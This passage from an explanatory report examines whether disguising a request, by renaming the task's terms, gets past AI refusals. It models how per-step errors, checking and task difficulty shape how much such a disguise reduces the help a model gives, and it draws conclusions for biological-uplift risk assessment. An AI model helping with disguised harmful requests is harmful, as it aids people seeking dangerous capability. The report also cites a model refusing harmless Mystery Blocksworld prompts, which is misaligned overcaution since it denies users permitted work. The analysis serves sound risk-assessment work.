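A model that recognises the task behind the new names might also be able to refuse it. This is an inference, because the recognition studies used harmless tasks that gave models no reason to refuse. Recognition would also protect only against requests that a model recognises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many renamed planning tasks without any sign of recognising them.

Refusing every request that looks strange would be a poor substitute, because it would also block harmless ones, such as the Mystery Blocksworld prompts that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused. People have many ordinary reasons to send a model files full of arbitrary labels.

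### Small losses over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

pⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how strongly success on long tasks depends on the accuracy of each step. A ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time at 95% accuracy per step, but only about 35% of the time at 90%. A disguise that lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% would therefore preserve nearly 95% of the model's score on each step, but only 58% of its success rate on the ten-step task.

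Checking can undo most of this loss. If someone checks each step, catches every mistake and allows one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

A less reliable check helps less. If it catches a share c of the mistakes and never rejects a correct step, the chance of getting a step right becomes p + (1 − p)cp. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps.

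| Accuracy per attempt | No check | Check catches half of mistakes | Check catches all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |

With a perfect check, the drop from 95% to 90% lowers the chance of overall success by about 7 points instead of 25. The effect of a disguise may therefore depend less on the model than on whether the user can check its work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but in a laboratory a mistake may not show until the end, and a novice may not know which step caused it.

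These figures show how errors can build up, but they don't predict the outcome of a real project, where the steps are rarely independent. Suppose a model misreads a crucial label in 10% of tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong as a result, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is still right 90% of the time, but the whole task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%. Retrying the failed tasks would help little, because the model would probably misread the label again.

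The steps also differ in difficulty. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth, which takes manual skill, succeeds 20% of the time, the task succeeds about 18% of the time. Making the model perfect on the other nine would raise this only to 20%.

Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, without letting the models write out any reasoning. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely, though reasoning models largely avoided this effect. In a version where the model did all the steps in a single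 answer, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can seem to show that AI agents fail less often later in a task, but they can't establish this, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. If agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, those still running later are mostly on easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if it stays constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how the researcher Toby Ord first proposed that agents fail at a constant rate and later concluded that the rate declines.

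Checked retries can't be relied on either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent can therefore have the evidence it needs and not use it, much as GPT-4 made little use of error reports in Mystery Blocksworld. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

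### What a risk assessment can assume

Risk assessors can reasonably assume that disguising a request makes a model's answers somewhat worse on average, and that the loss is greater with weaker models and when the answer depends on what a name refers to. They can also assume that many novices will get less out of a model than it could achieve alone.

Developers should not count the performance a model loses on disguised requests as a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on it when arguing that a model is safe. The loss may also be much smaller in the next model, and an average is little guide to the loss for a skilled user or on a problem that needs no names.

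The laboratory trials also don't prove that models provide no uplift, since they tested novices with models from 2025 or earlier and had little statistical power to detect an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. According to the METR post, trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured at a computer doesn't establish that models would provide the same uplift in the laboratory.

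Mahato (2026) points out in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that a refusal rate doesn't measure how much useful information a model gives when it does answer. A model could refuse most disguised requests and still help considerably with the rest.

Risk depends not only on uplift but also on how many people would attempt something harmful and what other obstacles they face. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the 153-person trial and predicted that a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This forecast is only a judgement, but it shows that they expected risk to rise less than proportionally with uplift.

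A direct test would use harmless stand-in tasks and compare people who have only other tools, people who ask a model openly, and people whose requests reach the model in altered form. It would need to include both experts and novices. Without such a test, the cautious choice is to assume that a disguised request gets as much help as an open one, and to lower that estimate only when evidence for the particular model, task and kind of user supports doing so.
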